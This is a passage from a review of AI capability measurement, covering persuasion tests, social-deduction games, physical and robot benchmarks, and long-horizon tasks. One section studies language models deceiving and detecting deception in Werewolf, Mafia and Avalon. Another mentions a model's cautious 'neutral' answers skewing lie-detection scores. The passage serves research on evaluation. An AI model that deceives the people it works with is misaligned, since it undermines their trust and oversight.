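Simulated listeners make persuasion tests cheap, but language models may not find the same arguments convincing as people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed their mind. Each pair had one reply that had worked and one that hadn't. Eight models played the original poster, read the replies one at a time, and judged whether each had changed "their" view.

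The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.18. A person might not predict a stranger's reaction much better, so these figures don't measure how much the models differ from people. The pattern of errors is more informative. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

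A persuasion test with a simulated listener might therefore reward arguments that appeal to language models in particular. This could strengthen or weaken the test's correlation with capability. Nobody has compared the nine tests' rankings with results from people. When Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a Claude model as the listener, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, which is fairly good agreement, but both listeners were language models.

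Even one language model can produce conflicting rankings when it plays different people. In Reduce Meat, GPT-4.1-mini played a persona who was easy to persuade and another who was hard to persuade, and the two rankings of the fifteen models had a correlation of −0.30. This difference is not visible in the test's average score. Using the same listener model across tests should also make their rankings more alike, as a shared format does, so the average correlation of 0.25 might have been lower with more varied listeners.

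### Producing and detecting deception

Many studies of deception by language models use party games such as Mafia and Werewolf, in which a secret minority tries to avoid discovery while the majority tries to identify its members and vote them out. Winning requires deceiving others when a model is in the minority and detecting deception when it is in the majority, so an overall win rate mixes the two abilities.

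*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measured deception and lie detection separately in 100 games of Werewolf with eight AI players each. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged it. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 72% of the time, and they caught 48% of the deceptive statements. Speakers labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive, so players who called every statement deceptive would have been right about as often and caught all the deceptive ones.

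The speakers' own labels are also a doubtful standard, since many came from honest villagers who had only held something back. The paper reports that werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns, but its results table implies 76%. It also doesn't compare different models, so it can't show whether either skill correlates with general capability.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared deception by AI and human players. They ran 35 games of Mafia among copies of GPT-4o, with two secret mafia members per game, and collected transcripts of 28 games among people. GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts up to the end of each day and named two suspects. It identified at least one mafia member in 52.3% of its readings of the AI games and 58.6% of those of the human games. Guessing would have succeeded in about 38% and 40%, respectively.

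Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceived better, but a six-point gap is too small to support this. With 111 readings of AI games and 87 of human ones, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to 20 points, and allowing for repeated readings of the same games would widen it. The AI players also wrote far more, about 29,500 words per game compared with about 430 for the people, so the detector may have been responding to length or style.

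Researchers can test lie detection on its own by showing every model the same recorded lies. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIDA, a benchmark of 2,360 statements from filmed games of Werewolf between people. Twelve models judged whether each statement was true, false or neutral, given what the speaker knew at the time. Neutral statements, such as questions and guesses, were the most common.

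The ranking of the models depended on how Kang and colleagues scored the answers. In the films of novice players, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the third-highest accuracy on all statements (71.7%) but the lowest on statements that were true or false (4.7%), because it nearly always answered "neutral". Llama-3-8B ranked second to last on all statements but first on those that were true or false. Across the twelve models, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.70 in these films and −0.26 in those of experienced players. In a factor analysis, lie detection could therefore have a positive or a negative loading, depending on which measure was used. Kang and colleagues attribute the neutral answers to cautious training. If they are right, this is another case of willingness affecting a score that is supposed to measure ability.

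People hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, but AI models do. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) had ten models play a simplified version of Mafia in which one player has to decide which of two others is lying. Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Lie detection could therefore have a substantial loading, or form its own factor, among models even if it can't among people.

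Larger models had no consistent advantage at deceiving or detecting deception in these games. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) found the opposite for deception in an earlier generation of models, where more advanced models played the killer better in 18 of 24 comparisons.

Training can also improve detection without making a model more capable in general. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (*AVCORP*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to find the hidden traitors in Avalon, a similar game. On 25 games left out of training, this small model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5. Language models wrote most of the dialogue in the training games, so the detector may partly have learned their habits. But it also outperformed its untrained version in 20 games between people, which suggests it learned something more general too.

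### Game ratings and general benchmarks

To measure how deception relates to the general factor, researchers need game results and benchmark scores for the same models. No such comparison seems to cover dozens of models. The closest is *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), which ran ten models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, through 22 games and correlated the models' game ratings with standard benchmarks.

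| Rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games, such as Werewolf | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Simple strategic games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Economic games, such as bargaining | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The correlation of 0.81 in the first row suggests that success in games of deception follows general capability about as closely as many ordinary benchmarks do. However, with ten models, its 95% interval is about 0.37 to 0.95, and such a wide range of model sizes tends to strengthen correlations. The rating also combines both sides of each game. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B were both average as spies, but GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten at playing against the spies and Qwen2.5-3B was the worst.

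Some of the low scores in economic games reflect the goal a model pursued rather than a capability the benchmarks miss. In the bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. Accepting earned it more tokens than refusing would have, but the player with more tokens at the end wins, so a model that maximizes its own total will lose however well it can reason about the game.

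Keeping secrets is a better candidate for a separate skill. In two of the games, He and colleagues measured how often models avoided revealing a secret word or location to their opponents. These measures correlated at 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, which tests whether a model can track what each person in a conversation knows. The sample is too small to establish the difference, but the result is specific enough to check with more models.

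*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), a study of how models learn from experience, found that win rates in eight two-player games had a rank correlation of at most 0.66 with any of nine existing benchmarks. These links are weaker than those for the hidden-role games, but most of the difference could be because the two-player games were not mainly about deception.

### Scores that depend on the opponent

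Tests with an opponent rarely enter a score matrix because their raw scores aren't comparable between studies. If one laboratory tests its model against weak opponents and another against strong ones, the win rates will partly measure the opponents' strength. Under the Elo system for rating chess players, for example, a player should win 64% of games against an opponent rated 100 points lower, but only 36% against one rated 100 points higher.

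Dementaviciute and colleagues left out social deduction games for this reason.

Using the same opponent for every model requires the least testing, and Dementaviciute and colleagues did this with a simulated listener. Their nine tests require only 2,480 scored attempts per model, so running them on the 96 models in Zhu's main analysis would be feasible. However, a model can score well by exploiting weaknesses peculiar to that opponent. A fixed opponent also becomes too easy as models improve, and replacing it means retesting the earlier models.

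Recorded games, such as those in MIDA, avoid the problem for lie detection because every model judges the same statements. But they can't test how well a model lies or whether it would have asked the speaker a revealing question.

A tournament can estimate a rating for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. In each of their two-player and team games, He and colleagues had every pair of models play six matches. Ten models form 45 pairs, which makes 270 matches per game, while 96 models form 4,560 pairs and would need 27,360. Organisers can avoid most of these matches by playing only some of the pairs, as in chess. But a single rating per model can't describe results in which model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because ratings place all models in one order of strength.

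He and colleagues also caution that ratings are relative to the players involved, so they don't measure social intelligence on an absolute scale. This matters less for factor analysis, because standardising the scores discards their absolute level. But all the models still have to be rated within the same connected set of matches.

Costa and Vicente's solution also separates the skills. Their simplified game has three roles: a mafia member who lies, a detective who knows the truth, and a villager who has to choose between them. They model the probability p that the mafia member wins as

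log(p / (1 − p)) = v(m − d)

Here m is the mafia member's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between the two. If m and d are equal, or v is zero, the mafia member wins half the time. If v = 1 and m exceeds d by 1, they win 73% of the time.

Ten models can fill the three roles in 1,000 ways, but the formula needs only 30 numbers to predict all the results. Costa and Vicente estimated these numbers from 14,000 games covering 140 of the combinations. For combinations left out of the estimation, the squared error was 77% lower than from always predicting an even chance. But the same model filled at least two of the roles in every combination they played, so they haven't tested the formula on games between three different models. The approach also requires a game simple enough for one equation to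 describe, and a negotiation or a long debate may not be.

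## Physical skills

Most batteries also lack tests of physical skill, a term that covers three different abilities. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a crowded shelf. A model might be able to tell from a photograph which object is in front of the cup, work out that the robot should move the jug before reaching for the cup, or control the arm well enough to bring the cup back without breaking it. A model that is good at one of these may be bad at another, and researchers have mostly compared models on the first.

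### Answering questions about the physical world

In *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Zaruhi Navasardyan and Hrant Davtyan analysed 51 models on twelve benchmarks of "physical AI". The models include general chat models such as GPT-5 and models trained for robotics such as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Navasardyan and Davtyan took 405 scores from published reports and ran the tests themselves for another 159, which filled 92% of the score matrix.

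Ten of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, with questions such as how far away an object is or what a scene would look like from another viewpoint. In the other two, the model gives the coordinates of a point in an image, such as an empty spot where a robot could put something down.

All the rank correlations between the benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.487, and the first principal component accounted for 55.2% of the variance. To find out what this component measures, Navasardyan and Davtyan compared it with the first principal component of nine benchmarks that don't test spatial understanding, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and a test of reading documents. The two components had a rank correlation of 0.95 across 32 models (95% interval 0.82 to 0.97).

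They then removed the part of each physical score that this general component predicted. The average correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. The second average ignores minus signs, so even unrelated scores would produce about 0.12 in a sample of this size. The effect varied greatly from pair to pair:

| Pair of benchmarks | What they test | Before | After |
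|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a place in an image | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | Judging position and depth in one image | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ERQA and MindCube | Robot-related reasoning; combining several views | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | Robot-related reasoning; judging position | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | Understanding a video tour; comparing images | 0.00 | −0.36 |

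The tests in each of the first two pairs are near-duplicates that measure the same narrow skill as well as general capability. When Navasardyan and Davtyan averaged each of these pairs into a single test, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places in the overall ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had benefited from two tests of pointing, fell eight.

The other eleven benchmarks explained only 32% to 38% of the variance in RealWorldQA, RoboSpatial and BLINK. These three may measure something distinct, or their scores may just be noisy. Their limited number of questions accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in each, which is too little to explain the result. But noise could also come from combining published scores from many laboratories. In 25 cases the figures conflicted, and the audit used the median.

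The audit is good evidence that a neglected domain can load on the general factor once researchers test it. It is weaker evidence about the factor found in written tests, because six of the nine comparison benchmarks also use images or video. The physical component correlated at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro and 0.73 with GPQA Diamond, both text-only, but across only 16 and 23 models respectively. The models range from one billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and the 0.95 correlation isn't adjusted for size or release date. Most tests in both the physical and comparison sets are multiple-choice, which may raise the correlation further.

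Specialised training also seems to matter. Navasardyan and Davtyan ranked the models on four benchmarks that overlap relatively little, and a version of HY-Embodied-0.5 with about four billion parameters came sixth, just ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro. We would not expect this result if performance depended only on a single general ability.

None of the twelve benchmarks requires a model to move anything. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that they can't tell whether the skills left after removing general capability are the ones a robot needs.

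### Planning a robot's actions

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models, which process both images and text, make decisions for a simulated household robot. The model sees the house through the robot's cameras and chooses commands such as "moveto", "pickup" and "handover", which the simulator carries out. In one of the 750 scored episodes, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. The robot has to move the cup, because the child could still reach it if the robot only refused.

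Scoring depends on where objects end up, which commands the model gave and, where necessary, another model's judgement of what the robot said. A high score shows that the model chose commands well, but not that it could control the robot's fingers. Ordinary vision-language models can take the test, so researchers could add it to an existing score matrix fairly easily.

Other tests require a model to control a robot by writing programs. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026), models control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects and passing them from one hand to the other. The model estimates where objects are from camera images and decides where to move the gripper, while shared software works out the joint movements. A hidden program checks the physical result. These tasks are closer to manipulation than LUDIUS is, but the software still handles the hardest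 parts of motor control.

Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3% across nine configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it. GPT-6 Astra did best, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 49% of attempts with one software setup and 45% with another. In 280 of the 491 failures, the gripper was not confirmed to have reached the right place. In another 199, it reached the right place, but the robot didn't gain control of the object or didn't complete the step.

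The amount of help a model receives can change what such a test measures. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write robot programs for seven tasks. Success rates fell when the models had to use basic functions, such as those for calculating joint positions, instead of ready-made ones designed by people. Newer models did better, so a correlation between these scores and general capability would partly reflect release dates. With only one attempt at writing the code, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of programs written by experts.

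This approach also works outside simulation. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), general-purpose coding agents controlled real robots and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations.

### Does a better general model make a better robot?

Many robots use a robot policy rather than programs written by a chat model. A robot policy is a system trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers often build one by further training a vision-language model, so researchers can check whether a model with higher general benchmark scores becomes a better policy.

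Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, did this with nine vision-language models. They added a small component to each that outputs movements, trained all nine in the same way, and tested them in three simulated environments. They then calculated how success correlated with the original models' general scores:

| Simulated benchmark | Correlation with general score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
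| Calvin | 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| SimplerEnv | −0.36 | −0.83 to 0.40 |
| Libero, long tasks | −0.19 | −0.76 to 0.54 |

The Calvin result mostly reflects a gap between two groups of models, so it supports a general factor less strongly than it appears to. The six Qwen models averaged between 3.86 and 4.14 tasks in a row out of five, and the smallest of them did best. The other three models averaged between 3.10 and 3.51. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable general scores for those three, so they used a few specialised tests and reduced the results by an approximate amount.

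The two negative correlations are also weak evidence. Seven of the nine models scored between 43% and 47% on Libero, and the two that did better were the smallest in the study. On SimplerEnv, each score came from only 96 attempts.

Models that score well on one of the three benchmarks don't reliably score well on the others. In the published scores, Calvin correlates with SimplerEnv at −0.67 and with Libero at −0.20, while SimplerEnv and Libero correlate at 0.17. If these figures hold up with more models, manipulation tests lack the consistent positive correlations that other benchmarks show. A single manipulation benchmark would then be a poor measure of general physical skill, whatever its correlation with the general factor.

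A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates answering questions from moving objects more directly. They trained models on questions about space and robotics before turning them into policies, and found that better answers did not lead to better control, at least with this kind of training. One dataset raised a model's score by about 15% on VSI-Bench, one of the twelve benchmarks in the audit, but the model's Calvin result hardly changed (3.86 before and 3.85 after). Another raised performance on its own robot-related questions by 60%, while the Calvin result fell to 3.76.

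General training still matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model from scratch on robot data alone, its Calvin result fell from 3.86 to 1.38 and its SimplerEnv success rate fell from 48% to 16%. All nine models in the main comparison had extensive general training, and the limited variation among them may have weakened the correlations.

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.15 between scores on questions about images and SimplerEnv success. This isn't an independent replication, because it reused eight models from Zhang and colleagues' study. The paper also introduced a measure of whether scenes that a model represents as similar require similar robot movements. This measure correlated more strongly with SimplerEnv success, at 0.68, but with eight models the 95% interval just includes zero.

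The relationship may also depend on how developers train the policy. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compared nine vision-language models and found only a weak link between their general strength and robot performance under ordinary training. The link became more consistent when the training data also described the robot's reasoning and intended movements in words. Manipulation may therefore have a low loading partly because current training methods make poor use of the general model's knowledge.

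### Why a large score matrix is hard to build

Researchers would need manipulation results and general benchmark scores for dozens of models to estimate a loading with any precision. No published study seems to have this data. One obstacle is that the system controlling the robot often differs from the system tested on general benchmarks. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that robot policies don't fully keep the language ability of the models they were built from. An analyst who pairs a policy's success rate with the original model's MMLU-Pro score therefore combines results from two different systems.

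Some robots use two models, a planner that splits a job into steps and a policy that carries them out. In *Chain of Interaction Benchmark (COIN)*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined two planners, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with three robot policies. COIN's 90 simulated tasks include finding objects hidden in cabinets, and its scores cover success, smoothness of movement, control of the gripper and answers to questions about the scene. The success rate measures a planner and a policy together, so it can't go in GPT-4o's row of a score matrix without some way of separating their contributions.

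Laboratories testing real robots may also have different arms, cameras and lighting, and even robots of the same type vary slightly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) reduced this problem by comparing policies in pairs. An evaluator chose a task, ran two unidentified policies from nearly the same starting position, scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better. Seven universities took part, all with the same type of robot.

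RoboArena ranked robot policies more accurately than a conventional test with 44 attempts per policy. But its seven policies can't show how manipulation relates to general capability, because the models they started from hardly differed in general capability. All seven were built from PaliGemma, a vision-language model, or from a robot model based on it.

Real trials are also slow. To check their ranking, Atreya and colleagues ran 4,284 attempts, or 612 per policy. Doing the same for 96 policies would take 58,752 attempts. At three minutes each, including resetting the scene, that is about 2,900 hours, or a year of eight-hour days for one robot. Fewer attempts would save time but make the scores less precise. With 44 attempts, the standard error would be up to 7.5 percentage points.

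Simulation is faster and easier to repeat, but popular simulated benchmarks can become too easy. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports success rates of about 97% on LIBERO, well above those of Zhang and colleagues' deliberately simple policies. Scores this high leave little variance to analyse and may reflect movements memorised from the demonstrations. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) proposes comparing policies against a simple program that finds the most similar recorded scenes and reuses the movements that followed. Changing the tasks also helps. The policies compared in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* ranged from 24% to 87% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and layouts.

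Researchers could build a matrix of scores more easily with tests in which chat models write robot programs, because the same model can take both the manipulation test and the general benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt in CodeActionBench took about eight minutes, so all 75 attempts would take about ten hours one after another, and researchers can run many simulations at once. They would still need several manipulation benchmarks to detect a separate manipulation factor. The results would apply only to robots controlled by model-written programs, not to policies trained on demonstrations.

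## Long tasks and extended projects

A model that can do short tasks may still fail at long ones, because small errors accumulate, early plans stop fitting the situation, and bad decisions may become apparent too late to fix. Most benchmark tasks are too short for these problems to matter much, so a battery of them could fail to measure an ability to sustain work, if models have such an ability.

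### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail. The model then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table compares a model that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 99.9% right.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
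| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Short tests can barely separate a model that gets 1% of steps wrong from one that gets 0.1% wrong. On 100 one-step questions, the weaker model has a 37% chance of a perfect score. On ten 500-step tasks, the stronger model would finish about six and the weaker one usually none. The weaker model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 69 steps and the stronger one on tasks of about 693, so making a tenth as many errors allows tasks ten times as long.

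Neither model in this example has a special ability for long tasks, and the stronger one is ahead at every length. A long test could still look like a separate dimension in a factor analysis if the short test is too easy. When all the models in a sample get between 99% and 99.9% of short questions right, their order on the short test is largely luck, so their short scores will correlate weakly with their long ones.

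A test can also be too long to distinguish between models. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened the same kind of simulated physical task in stages. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and finally 7%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. The models were nearly equal on the shortest and longest versions, so any real difference between them could appear only at the lengths in between.

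### Recovery and decisive steps

The calculation changes if a model can notice and repair its own errors. If it repairs a share q of them, the chance that a step causes lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − q). A model with 99% accuracy that repairs 95% of its errors has a 0.05% chance of lasting damage per step, so it completes a 500-step task 78% of the time. A model with 99.9% accuracy that cannot repair its errors completes the same task 61% of the time, although it would score higher on short questions.

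Short tests may therefore plausibly miss the ability to recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

Real errors are not independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six results would have agreed on only 3% of tasks.

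Models often fail a task because it requires something they can't do, rather than because of a random error. A longer task is more likely to include such a requirement. It also draws on more skills, so long projects could be good measures of the general factor instead of exceptions to it.

### An index with four abilities

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with four abilities instead of one. The Lab wanted to compare models with people, and a single number could not describe both. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

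The formula resembles the one behind Ai2's BenchMIRT, with four abilities instead of two and an allowance for guessing:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. As before, the θs are abilities, the a's are a benchmark's weights on them (always positive here) and d is its difficulty. Because the terms are added, the model assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one, which is doubtful for long projects, where one missing skill can ruin the result. The Lab also tried a version that required every skill at once, but the calculation did not converge.

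The Lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it:

| Axis | Defining benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), VPCT |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions from WMDP and GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, all of which involve long tasks |
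| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests, such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

The best evidence for several axes is that they predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did, raising the total log-probability of those scores by about 1,000 (standard error 33). Four axes also predicted the scores better than three, with a total log-probability 191 higher. Only about 50 of the scores came from people, so differences between people and models probably don't explain most of the gain.

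The identity of the axes is less certain. The data filled only 6% of the score matrix, so the Lab had to estimate four abilities from about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The Lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as non-experts at every skill, and favoured solutions in which each model family improved from one release to the next. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes, but four placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis. Those four runs also moved 18 older or smaller models on that axis, but not the leading ones.

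The Legacy QA axis partly reflects which models developers tested. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no scores for models released after about mid-2024, so newer models' positions on this axis come from the analysis's assumptions. The agentic axis could have the reverse problem, since benchmarks of long tasks are new and mostly have scores for recent models.

Four axes are also compatible with a general factor, because a model's four abilities can rise together. The assumption that newer releases improve makes a joint rise more likely. The Lab's result supports an agentic dimension like one end of Burnham's second component, but doesn't show how independent that dimension is of general capability.

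### Time horizons beyond a working day

METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take humans, and models typically finish several times faster when they succeed. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the problems. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

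In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who attempted the same tasks, which makes human performance a less useful yardstick.

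METR's previous set of tasks had already become too easy, and METR considers its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it.

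This uncertainty makes it hard to correlate horizons with general capability among models of similar age. At the current rate, horizons grow about threefold in six months, while the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the lower end. Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because the models attempt the same tasks, but much of the ranking among models released within six months of each other could still be noise. Samples that cover many years avoid this problem but reintroduce the date trend that Epoch AI warns about.

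The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

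Other errors matter less for factor analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR had timed unusually fast or slow people. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount would not change the correlations between log horizons and other scores.

Even the longest checkable tasks leave out work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If every model fails a task, its scores don't vary, so it can't load on any factor, however important the skill is.

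### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelancing, which together took professionals more than 6,000 hours. An agent attempts each project in full, and evaluators judge whether the result meets professional standards. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the median project at 11.5 hours of human work and the mean at 28.9.

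Scores have risen quickly. The July figures in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date of results | Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
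| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Remote Labor Index could hardly rank models until recently. The five older systems that the Center for AI Safety lists had completed between three and ten projects each, so luck could easily have changed their order. This uncertainty also weakens the four-axis index, which used the Remote Labor Index to help define its agentic axis before the November scores existed. The current scores of 21% and 41% differ by far more than their sampling errors, which are about three percentage points each.

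新智元 reports that projects that took people longer were not systematically harder for AI, whereas longer programming tasks generally are. Many of the projects involve 3D models, video or architectural drawings, so a low score may reflect weak vision or unfamiliar software. An axis based on this benchmark therefore measures more than the ability to sustain long work.

Scores on long tasks also depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools and manages its work. In the July tests, this software had a separate agent check each result and send it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that on long tasks such software can matter more than the choice between similarly capable models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long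 tasks, found no controlled comparison that separates the software's effect from the model's.

Shared software could create a misleading factor, just as a shared test format could. If one developer has better software for agents, its models will score higher on every long benchmark that uses that software.

### Long runs and general capability

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, made one of the few direct comparisons between long runs and ordinary benchmarks. They tested ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks from two benchmarks, with runs of up to 12 hours on one of them. Models could keep improving their solutions throughout a run. They also summarised each model's scores on 29 other benchmarks with five principal components. The first had positive weights on all 29, and the second contrasted agentic work with knowledge and reasoning.

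They then described each model's progress on a category of tasks as

log(s / (1 − s)) = A + Bg

Here s is the average score, and g is time on a logarithmic scale, from 0 at the first checkpoint to 1 at the end of the run. A is the starting level and B is the later growth, and each is a separate weighted sum of the five components. Different capabilities predicted A and B. In formal mathematics, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at similar levels and then moved apart, so a short test would have given them similar scores.

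The benchmark scores improved the forecasts only slightly. Zheng and colleagues fitted the curves to the early part of each run and predicted the rest with a typical error of 2.31 points. The error was 2.52 with separate curves for each model and no benchmark information, and 3.10 for a forecast of no further progress. All of these forecasts used the model's own early progress, so they don't show whether general capability alone could predict the result of a long run.

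The evidence about particular capabilities is weaker still, since each category had only four or five models. In optimisation tasks, eight of the 29 benchmarks had a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with how often a model was still improving near the end. With five models, an unrelated benchmark reaches 0.70 about 12% of the time, so three or four would be expected to do so by chance, and more in some categories because the benchmarks correlate with each other. Across categories, the benchmarks correlated more strongly with final scores than with late improvement, which suggests that general capability is a better predictor of a model's final score than of whether it keeps improving.

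Simulated businesses test sustained operation, in which time passes and costs build up whether or not the model acts. *AutoVend* (2026) distinguishes this from long work toward a fixed goal. In Vending-Bench 2, for instance, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 steps.

Some simulations deliberately delay feedback. In Claude Fable 5's best run on *CEO-Bench* (2026), the simulated company's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days, then grew to $12.6 million by the end of the run. The model would have abandoned its strategy if it had judged it by the first month's results.

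Such runs can still give reliable rankings. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 models each run a business ten times. It repeatedly split the runs into halves, and the rankings from the halves had an average correlation of 0.90. But all the runs used the same simulated world, so the ranking may partly reflect which models suit that world.

No study seems to have correlated results from these business simulations with general capability. Existing scores would allow a first attempt, but they cover only 15 models, so the estimate would be imprecise. A correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.89. Zhu's tests of paid work did not form a separate factor, but they involve much shorter tasks than running a business for a year.

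Forecasting is partly comparable to long tasks, because planning far ahead requires predicting the results of one's actions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to predict events in a simulated world. Across 31 models, accuracy at the shortest range had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the correlation was somewhat lower when the researchers included predictions further ahead. The drop could mean that distant forecasts require different abilities, or just that they are noisier. The models don't have to act on their forecasts or revise a plan.

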